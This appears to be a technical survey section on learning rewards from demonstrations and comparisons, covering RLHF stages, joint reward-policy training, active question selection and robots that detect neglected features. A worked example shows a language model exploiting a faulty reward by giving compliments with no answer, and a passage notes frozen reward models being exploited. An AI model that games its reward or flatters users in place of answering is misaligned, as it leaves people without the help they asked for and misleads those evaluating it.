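One objection is that collecting failures is expensive and dangerous, and that a model could estimate its uncertainty instead. Tian and colleagues reply that a model can hardly learn how often it wrongly rates something as good if it is trained only on successes. They mainly want laboratories to stop discarding the failures that already happen in routine work.

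LEOPARD can train on such failures, but its standard ordering could rank them too low. Tian and colleagues consider a failure most informative when it strongly violates what people want but looks like progress. A robot that carries a cup across the room and spills it at the last moment has done much better than one moving its arm at random. LEOPARD would rank the spill below the random movement, because the pool includes the agent's first attempts. The network might then learn that carrying the cup was bad.

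Brown, Ek and Mullins met a version of this problem on Cliff Walking, where the agent's early attempts could be as bad as the failed demonstrations. There they ranked good demonstrations above both the failures and the agent's behaviour, but didn't require the agent's behaviour to rank above the failures. That would be a better default for real failures. The network could still learn from the difference between a delivered cup and a spilled one, and a person could compare the spill with the agent's own attempts where the order matters.

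## Language models: one reward fitted to both kinds of data

LEOPARD trains one reward network on demonstrations and comparisons together. Developers of language models usually keep the two apart. For a language model, a trajectory is a written response to a prompt, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard sequence, usually called RLHF:

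1. Supervised fine-tuning. A model that has already learned from a large amount of text trains to reproduce responses that people wrote to sample prompts.
2. Reward modelling. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Optimisation. Reinforcement learning raises the reward of the model's responses, usually with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

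The first step gives the learner a competent starting policy, as imitation did in the Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies usually repeat the sequence, because they keep updating their comparisons and reward models.

### The penalty as a prior over behaviour

The third step looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over its own responses, of

R(x, y) − λ ln[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

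Here y is a response to the prompt x, R is the reward model's score, π_SFT is the fine-tuned policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / λ)

This follows because the objective equals a constant minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from the policy in the formula. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same.

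The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the fine-tuned policy as the prior. The demonstrations used for fine-tuning therefore give a prior over responses, rather than over rewards as in DemPref. Most papers write β for λ, although a large λ makes the reward count for less and a large rationality coefficient makes it count for more.

In this example with made-up numbers, a model can answer a medical question in three ways, and the reward model has wrongly learned to score compliments highly.

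| Response | Fine-tuned model | Reward | λ = 5 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 70% | 0 | 65% | 41% | 10% |
| Answer with an example | 29% | 1 | 33% | 47% | 31% |
| Compliments and no answer | 1% | 3 | 2% | 12% | 59% |

With a strong penalty, the demonstrations protect the model from the faulty reward, but they also keep it from learning much from the comparisons. They don't correct the reward at any penalty strength, because the reward model's training loss is the sum of −ln P(chosen response preferred | R) over the comparisons and includes no demonstrations. Demonstrations can affect the reward only indirectly, for example when the fine-tuned model writes the responses that people compare.

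### Fitting the reward to both

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, look for the reward R that maximises

α × (log-probability of the demonstrations under π_R) + (log-probability of people's choices under R)

where π_R is the best policy for R once the penalty is included. The number α sets how much the demonstrations count. At α = 0 they drop out, which leaves the reward model and optimisation step of the staged recipe.

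The first term contains a sum over every possible response, but Li and colleagues show that the learner can follow its slope without computing the sum. The learner raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of a response drawn from π_R. DeepIRL makes the same two changes. If the policy keeps up with changes in the reward, the two changes cancel on average once its responses match the demonstrations, so the gap between the two rewards doesn't grow forever.

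Finding π_R exactly after every change to the reward would take too long, so the algorithm alternates:

1. It improves the policy against the current reward by reinforcement learning.
2. It draws a demonstration, a new response from the policy, and a comparison from the stored data.
3. It adjusts the reward to favour the demonstration over the new response, and the chosen response over the rejected one.

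Li and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, repeating these steps approaches a point where the slope of the objective is zero, though that point may not be the best reward overall.

In the medical example with λ = 0.5, suppose the demonstrators gave the three answers at the same rates as the fine-tuned model. The policy now gives compliments 59% of the time, while the demonstrators did so 1% of the time, so the demonstration term sharply lowers the reward for compliments, a correction that the staged recipe lacks.

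In the same example, the demonstration term stops changing the reward only when the policy matches the demonstrators again. If the penalty is measured relative to the fine-tuned model, this happens when all three responses have equal reward. The demonstrations then mainly limit how much the comparisons change the reward. Li and colleagues avoid this in their theoretical comparison by starting from a policy that treats all responses alike, but their language experiments start from fine-tuned models. In those experiments, the jointly trained 1-billion-parameter model stayed closer to its starting point than the staged one, as expected if the demonstrations have this limiting effect.

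### Do separate stages waste data?

Li and colleagues argue that staged training ignores how much data each estimate is based on. In their example, two responses are equally good, so an ideal model would give each half the time. The table shows how often each method gives the first response.

| Data | Fine-tuned model | Staged training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations split 50–50, 10 comparisons split 6–4 | 50% | 60% | 51% |
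| 10 demonstrations split 6–4, 100 comparisons split 50–50 | 60% | 60% | 51% |

Joint training pools the counts, which gives 56 out of 110 in both rows. Staged training multiplies the odds from the two sources, so a chance imbalance in ten observations has its full effect no matter how many the other source has.

A developer can fix the first row without joint training by raising λ from 1 to 5, which brings the staged result down to 52%. No value of λ fixes the second row, because the reward learned from the comparisons is the same for both responses, so the policy stays at the fine-tuned 60%.

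The two methods also have different targets, even when their rewards are equal. Suppose 80% of demonstrations show the first of two responses, and 80% of comparisons favour it. A jointly trained model gives that response 80% of the time. Staged training multiplies the 4 to 1 odds from the demonstrations by the 4 to 1 odds from the comparisons, so the model gives it at odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. The higher figure is a mistake if the model should reproduce the variety in people's choices, but preferable if it should give the answer most people prefer.

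The argument for joint training is stronger when demonstrations leave something out. In a simulation with 50 possible responses, Li and colleagues drew demonstrations from only 45 of them and comparisons from all 50. The joint policy could produce the five missing responses, but the staged policy never could, because their prior probability was zero. A real language model gives almost every response some probability, but if that probability is tiny, the reward has to be very high to make up for it.

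Real data also rarely contain the same response twice, so there are no counts to pool. Any benefit depends on how well the reward network generalises from a demonstration on one prompt to responses on others.

### What the joint experiments compared

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test on simulated robots, giving the learner good demonstrations but only poor to middling trajectories to compare. On HalfCheetah, the demonstrations averaged 11,635 points and the preferred trajectories averaged 9,434. A reward model trained only on those comparisons has no examples of behaviour as good as the demonstrations, so it is a poor guide for improving a policy that already imitates them. Staged training did not improve on imitation, while joint training did better on all three robots despite starting from a random policy.

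The language experiments used models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, trained to be helpful and harmless. Joint training eventually beat staged training at every size. The table gives scores for the 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 demonstrations, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DPO plus a demonstration loss | 0.75 | 0.80 |
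| Staged RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Joint reward and policy | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward as λ ln(π/π_SFT) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The learner can then train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Joint training with 5,000 comparisons beat staged training with 10,000. If this result holds for real demonstrations, joint training would need far fewer comparisons. But the demonstrations here were preferred responses from a comparison dataset, all written by a language model, and another reward model gave the scores. The joint method also keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest responses. In the Atari study, frozen reward models were easy to exploit, so part of the gain may come from this updating rather than from the demonstrations. A fairer baseline would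 also update the reward model during staged training, for example by collecting new comparisons.

The larger test used Mistral 7B with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. The researchers' hardware couldn't run the original algorithm at this size, so they replaced its reinforcement learning step with DPO on pairs of the model's own responses, ranked by the learned reward model. The joint model averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the fine-tuned model. More than half of its lead over DPO came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The staged RLHF baseline was Zephyr, an existing model, rather than a matched run without the demonstration term.

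A separate test of the reward models is more informative, since joint training is meant to improve the reward. Adding demonstrations raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on chat, difficult chat and safety changed by about a percentage point or less, and fell on two of the three. The reward model seems to have learned something about reasoning from the demonstrations that it had not learned from the comparisons, but little about chat or safety.

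Putting more weight on the demonstrations did not help either. In the version that adds a demonstration loss to DPO, the benchmark average rose from 63.5% to 64.3% as the researchers cut the weight on that loss from 0.01 to 0.0001, the smallest value they tried.

### Joint training without a reward model

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, combine demonstrations and comparisons by training the policy on the fine-tuning loss and the DPO loss together, without fitting a separate reward. They worry that a second stage of training can erase the first, a concern Brown, Ek and Mullins raised about reward networks.

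Adding the two losses at every step increased running time by up to 58%. To reduce this overhead, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT update on only one loss at a time. ALRIGHT picks the loss at random with a fixed probability, and MAXRIGHT picks whichever loss is further from its best value, after weighting.

In tests of these methods on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each trained model's responses beat those in a set of test data. Models trained in stages won 57% to 66% of the time, and models trained with the alternating methods won 84% to 88%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the alternating methods scored between 0.8 points lower and 2.8 points higher than staged training.

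Forgetting doesn't easily explain the large gap in win rates. The usual recipe trains a model on demonstrations first, so forgetting should damage what it learned from them and leave its win rate on the comparison task high. Forgetting could lower the win rate if the model trained on comparisons first. Fernando and colleagues prove that for some data, staged training never reaches the best trade-off however long it runs, but in their proof, too, the model trains on comparisons first.

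Other evidence suggests that forgetting varies. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) classifies the forgetting in Fernando and colleagues' work as low, at about 2% on MMLU. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on successive sets of comparisons. The effect on earlier preferences ranged from partial loss to improvement, depending on the relationship between the objectives, the strength of their signals and the order of training. Both stages used comparisons, so this is only indirect evidence about whether models forget what they learned from demonstrations.

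### When the two sources disagree

A joint reward makes most sense when the same preferences lie behind both kinds of data, but often they don't. In Fernando and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and people supplied the comparisons. Even when people supply both, the demonstration writers may favour short answers and the annotators long ones. The joint objective then produces a compromise that depends on the amount of data and on α, and may suit neither group. Trusting one source less doesn't solve this, just as it doesn't with a driver's habits.

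Staged training also uses both sources, but keeps them in separate components. A developer can therefore replace a faulty reward model without repeating the fine-tuning, or change λ without refitting the reward. This is useful when a company keeps revising its data. The case for joint training is stronger when one source is scarce and the same people have provided both demonstrations and comparisons on similar prompts.

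### Choosing comparisons after fine-tuning

The sequence also allows DemPref's second idea, using what the demonstrations taught to choose the questions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which writes 16 responses to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small output networks predicts which response a person would prefer in each pair, and the learner asks about the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. Two identical responses would never be chosen, because every network would predict 50%. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule rejected the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

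With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched an ordinary staged learner that had 200,000. The staged learner compared only responses from the original fine-tuned model, whereas the new method updated both models after every 64 choices. That updating produced a large gain by itself, so better questions account for only part of the tenfold reduction in choices. A reward model supplied the choices in place of people. The paper's figure of a thousandfold reduction at a million choices is an extrapolation.

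*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs by a rule instead of at random when fine-tuning models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by DPO. Models trained on random pairs won about as often, and using the rule took roughly 20 times as long per cycle. The rule did prevent some collapses in general ability in the weakest model, Gemma 2B.

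The second half of that rule may be the problem, because it favours questions whose answers the model can already predict. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favours pairs with a large predicted gap, and it reports equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Its candidate responses come from 30 language models and so vary far more, and its selection rules use the uncertainty in the predicted rewards. Oh and colleagues drew every candidate from the model in training and had no separate estimate of that uncertainty. The missing estimate is the more likely explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also drew candidates from one model.

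In all three studies, AI models supplied the choices. The studies by Asghari et al. and Oh et al. also started every run from a fine-tuned model, so neither measured how many comparisons the demonstrations saved.

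## Deciding which parts of a demonstration to trust

DemPref uses a single number, β_D, to set how much the learner trusts a demonstration, but people rarely show every part of a task equally well. Someone guiding a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to a person nearby. A high β_D makes the learner too sure of what it infers about the person, while a low one makes it discount good evidence about the laptop. Extra demonstrations can make the learner more confident without making it more accurate, as when DemPref did worse with three demonstrations than with one on the Fetch task.

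In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu call a feature underspecified if it matters to the person but the demonstrations didn't reliably convey it. In the coffee example, they keep what was learned about the laptop from the demonstrations, erase what was learned about the bystander, and use comparisons to replace it.

### Neglect and indifference look the same

The learner first has to find out which features the person neglected. It uses a test from the same researchers' earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

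P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Each weight w appears only multiplied by its own coefficient β. If the product for the bystander is close to zero, the person may not care about the bystander (w near 0), or may care but not have been paying attention (β near 0). The demonstrations look the same in both cases because the mug passes the bystander at haphazard distances. A learner with a single β treats those haphazard distances as evidence that the distance doesn't matter.

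The test measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, because a feature that someone is controlling usually varies less. What counts as a lot of variation differs between features, so the researchers simulate demonstrators with every combination of attended and ignored features. They record how much each feature varies in samples of ten demonstrations when the demonstrator attends to it and when they don't.

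Suppose an object's distance typically has a standard deviation of 5 cm when demonstrators attend to it and 10 cm when they ignore it. In ten new demonstrations, the standard deviation is 5 cm for the laptop and 9 cm for the bystander. If the variances follow chi-squared distributions, which the researchers found to be roughly true in their simulations, the laptop's variance is about 18 times as likely if demonstrators attended to the laptop as if they ignored it. The bystander's variance is about 110 times as likely if they ignored the bystander as if they attended to the bystander. The learner multiplies these likelihoods across features and picks the most probable set of ignored features. Multiplying them assumes that the variances are independent, although steering away from a laptop may well mean steering towards a bystander.

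Features that don't matter, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary widely. To avoid pointless questions about them, the researchers ask a language model, GPT-5.2, whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored the feature. Someone who doesn't mind coffee near their old laptop will then answer at most a few unnecessary questions. The method is more likely to fail someone with an unusual concern about the apple. Instructions from the person could help. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2026) combines instructions with demonstrations to pick out the parts of a task that matter.

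The variance test can't detect a consistent mistake. A driver who always follows too closely keeps nearly the same gap every time, so the test counts the gap as well shown and the learner keeps the habit in its prior. The test can also count a feature as well shown when the scene itself keeps that feature nearly constant. If the bystander sat at the far end of the table in every demonstration, the distance would hardly vary, whether or not anyone was thinking about it. The experiments with this test use ten demonstrations, but Palan and colleagues settled on one for DemPref, and the learner can't compute a variance from one.

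### Asking the person to try again

The earlier paper's remedy is to name the neglected feature and ask for new demonstrations. The learner then gives the new demonstrations a high β on that feature and a low β on the other features, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In the study with 12 people and a physical arm, this weighting accounted for most of the benefit. With the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation raised the reward of the trajectories the robot chose by 0.021, where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. Without it, they lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as demonstrations given without any explanation. When the researchers applied the weighting to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But there is no good reason to assume that a person was concentrating on a feature the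 learner hasn't named.

The new demonstrations also had gaps. How far the arm stayed from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much across participants when the robot asked about the bystander as when it gave no guidance. Participants also interpreted the request differently. When told that the robot was unsure about distance to the laptop, some moved the arm as far away as they could, while others brought it closer than before, apparently to show a safe working distance.

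A comparison leaves less room for this kind of confusion, and the person doesn't have to control several features at once.

### Keep, flatten or hold near zero

To use the sorting in a prior, the learner needs a belief that it can edit one feature at a time. It draws samples from the belief that the demonstrations produced and fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean μ for the weights and a covariance matrix Σ for their spread. It then builds a corrected Gaussian with mean m and precision matrix Λ:

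corrected belief in w ∝ exp(−½ (w − m)ᵀ Λ (w − m))

Precision is the inverse of variance, so high precision means the learner has little uncertainty and zero precision means it has no information. As in DemPref, w has length at most 1.

This example uses made-up numbers and three features, each a distance the robot might need to keep. For simplicity, the weights are uncorrelated in the original belief. Standard deviations are in brackets.

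| Feature | True weight | Belief after demonstrations | Sorted as | Corrected mean | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.6 | 0.6 (0.2) | Well shown | 0.6 | 25 |
| Bystander | 0.6 | −0.1 (0.2) | Underspecified | 0 | 0 |
| Apple | 0 | 0.2 (0.3) | Irrelevant | 0 | 22.5 |

The exponent of the corrected belief is then

−½ [25(w_laptop − 0.6)² + 0 × w_bystander² + 22.5 × w_apple²]

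The learner keeps the laptop's mean and its precision, which is 1/0.2² = 25. If there were several well-shown features, the learner would also keep the correlations among them, but it drops any correlation between a well-shown feature and a feature of the other two kinds.

The demonstrations had produced a confident but wrong belief about the bystander's weight, since the true value of 0.6 is three and a half standard deviations above the mean. Setting the precision to zero removes that term, so the corrected belief no longer favours any value. The weight is still bounded, because all three weights have to fit inside the ball. If the laptop's weight is 0.6 and the apple's is 0, the bystander's lies between −0.8 and 0.8.

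The apple had a mean of 0.2, perhaps because it sat beside the laptop and the person seemed to be avoiding both. The learner moves this mean to zero and sets the precision to

λ = c × (median precision of the well-shown features)

where c is the share of ten language model answers that call the feature irrelevant. With nine such answers, λ = 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. The precision is finite, so a person who really does care about the apple can still change the learner's mind.

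### Why the questions turn to the bystander

The learner chooses comparisons by information gain, which favours questions whose answers it can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The correction changes which questions meet that description. The table gives the gain for three questions in the example. Each compares two trajectories that differ by one unit in a single feature, with β = 10 for the answers. The calculation treats the weights as independent and the bystander's corrected weight as uniformly distributed between −0.8 and 0.8.

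| Feature that differs | Gain from the original belief | Gain from the corrected belief |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Bystander | 0.31 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Apple | 0.41 bits | 0.35 bits |

With the original belief, the learner would ask about the apple first. With the corrected belief, the question about the bystander is worth twice as much as any other. Asking about the laptop is worth little in either case, because the learner is already almost certain of the answer.

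The correction also makes each answer shift the estimate more. If the person picks the trajectory that stays farther from the bystander, that answer raises the estimated weight from 0 to 0.38 when starting from the corrected belief, but only from −0.1 to 0.06 when starting from the original one. Three such answers raise the original estimate only to 0.16.

So directing the questions at the neglected features would not be enough if the learner kept its original belief. Merker, Walker and Bobu tested such a learner, and it recovered the reward more slowly than the one with the corrected prior.

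### Twenty kinds of neglect in simulation

Their simulations used two tabletop scenes, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. In one, an arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person. In the other, it carries a sharp utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations while completely ignoring one or two of the relevant features. There are ten ways to choose the ignored features in each scene, for a total of 20 configurations, and the researchers ran each with five random seeds.

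They scored each learner by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that it ranked highest. Both learners chose their questions by information gain, but the standard one started from the uncorrected demonstrations, as DemPref does. Averaged over all configurations, the learner with the corrected prior did 13.0% better than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Its largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated person had ignored both the distance to the bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. This is the best result among many combinations of neglected features and numbers of questions, so the averages are a better guide to what a designer can expect.

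Two other versions show where the gain came from. The first used the language model's judgement to hold the irrelevant weights near zero but left the neglected features alone. It did better than the standard prior but worse than the full correction, so erasing the misleading evidence about neglected features helped beyond filtering out irrelevant ones such as apples and bowls. The second replaced the original belief with its Gaussian summary and made no corrections. It did worse than the standard prior because real beliefs aren't exactly Gaussian. The corrections therefore more than made up for the loss from the approximation.

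The simulations suit the variance test because the simulated person either attends to a feature reliably or ignores it completely. A real person who partly attends to a feature would give a less clear result. Even in the simulations, the learner sometimes misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as underspecified. In the example, that mistake would reset the laptop's weight from 0.6 to 0, and the learned reward would not discourage the robot from going near the laptop until the person had answered enough questions to replace the lost evidence. In the coffee scene, before any questions were asked, such mistakes left a visible gap between the corrected prior and one built from the true classification. The learner never revises its classification as answers come in, although an answer that contradicts a trusted weight would be a good reason to do so.

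A neglected feature doesn't always need fixing. In the simulations for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot started out with a high reward when demonstrators had ignored the height above the table, because attending to the other three features also happened to produce good heights. Asking about such a feature brings little improvement.

The researchers also had a physical arm carry a knife past a stove and a cat in a kitchen. They learned the rewards offline and ran only the best trajectories on the arm. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard learner still brought the knife much closer to the cat than the learner with the corrected prior did, even after ten questions. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods behaved similarly, even one that asked random questions. The available trajectories varied so much in orientation that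 almost any comparison taught the robot something about it.

### Telling the person what to look at

The learner can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it when they compare the two trajectories. It then sets β to zero for every other feature in the Bradley–Terry formula. In the coffee example, the probability of preferring ξ₁ becomes

P(ξ₁ preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w_bystander × [Φ_bystander(ξ₁) − Φ_bystander(ξ₂)]))

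Because the answer no longer depends on the laptop, it is easier to interpret, but the learner never learns how much clearance from the laptop the person would trade for more clearance from the bystander.

This can distort the reward even when every answer is right. If the person always picks the trajectory farther from the bystander, every answer is evidence for a larger bystander weight. The weights must lie in a ball of radius 1, so if the bystander's weight reaches 0.9, the laptop's can be at most 0.44. The robot's reward would then weight the bystander at least twice as heavily as the laptop, although the two matter equally to the person.

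In the simulations with one neglected feature, adding explanations to the corrected prior helped at first, but the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. With two neglected features, explanations made little difference, perhaps because the questions could still weigh one neglected feature against the other. With the standard prior, the learner eventually did worse with explanations than without them in both scenes, whether the person had neglected one feature or two. Since the person was now answering as if the apple didn't exist, no answer could directly correct the learner's false belief about it.

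A better scheme would probably begin with questions about the neglected feature and return to broader ones once the learner has a rough idea of its weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu suggest something similar but haven't tested it. They note that changing the instructions halfway through might make the questions harder to answer.

### Twelve people, with and without explanations

Their study with people used the coffee scene and tested the prior and the explanations separately. Each of the 12 participants trained the robot under all four combinations of prior (standard or corrected) and explanation (present or absent). In each condition, participants answered ten questions for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the bystander. They watched the movements in a simulator because a physical arm making arbitrary movements near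 people would be unsafe.

After ten questions, the corrected prior and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Their separate effects were about the same size, and using them together improved the reward by more than the sum of those effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction).

Surprisingly, explanations helped with the standard prior, although in the simulations they eventually did harm with that prior. Ten questions may be too few for the harm to appear. Also, without an explanation, the simulated person still weighed all the features consistently, which is difficult for a real person watching two moving arms.

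The scoring may have favoured explanations too. The researchers told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the bystander. They then scored each robot against a reward fixed in advance, so a participant who cared much more about spills than about the laptop would have appeared to teach the robot badly. Explanations reduce this problem because they ask people to judge a single feature, and everyone has the same instructions about that feature. Part of the improvement may come from keeping people's own priorities out of their answers, which would be a disadvantage for a robot meant to learn those priorities.

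The result for the corrected prior has other limits. Participants gave no demonstrations. They all began each task from the same starting belief, which came from a simulated demonstrator who completely ignored the relevant feature. The three good trajectories that participants watched beforehand only made them familiar with the task. The researchers also gave the learner the correct sorting of the features. The study is good evidence that the correction helps people who begin from those two faulty beliefs, but the benefit could be much smaller with beliefs from real demonstrations and sorting from the variance test.

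Participants found questions easier to answer when they came with an explanation (p = 0.002), and found the purpose of those questions easier to understand (p = 0.026). Bıyık and colleagues report that one of the people who trained DemPref's robot arm had asked for this kind of help. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their overall rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

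### Is answering easier than demonstrating?

Asking questions instead of requesting new demonstrations only makes sense if answering is less work for the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu compared the workload ratings from their two studies in the conditions where the robot gave an explanation. Both studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire whose six scales they averaged into a score from 0 to 100.

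| Rating | Answering questions | Guiding the arm by hand | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Answering was clearly less physically demanding, and that one scale accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in overall workload. The rest is small enough to be chance. With 12 different people in each study, only a large difference would have shown up reliably.

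Explanations seem to matter as much as the switch to questions. Participants rated the overall workload of answering questions without explanations at about 25, no lower than guiding the arm by hand with an explanation. Adding explanations cut the rating to about 17. In the demonstration study, explanations made no significant difference to workload, since people still had to move the same arm along the same route.

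The comparison also leaves out time and results. People gave three demonstrations per task, at about 17 seconds each, and answered ten questions per task, but the researchers didn't test which produced the better reward. The workload of answering questions doesn't include the ten demonstrations that the variance test needs before the first question. At the same pace, those would take nearly three minutes, plus the time to reset the arm. Someone who starts with DemPref's single demonstration could spend that time answering more questions.
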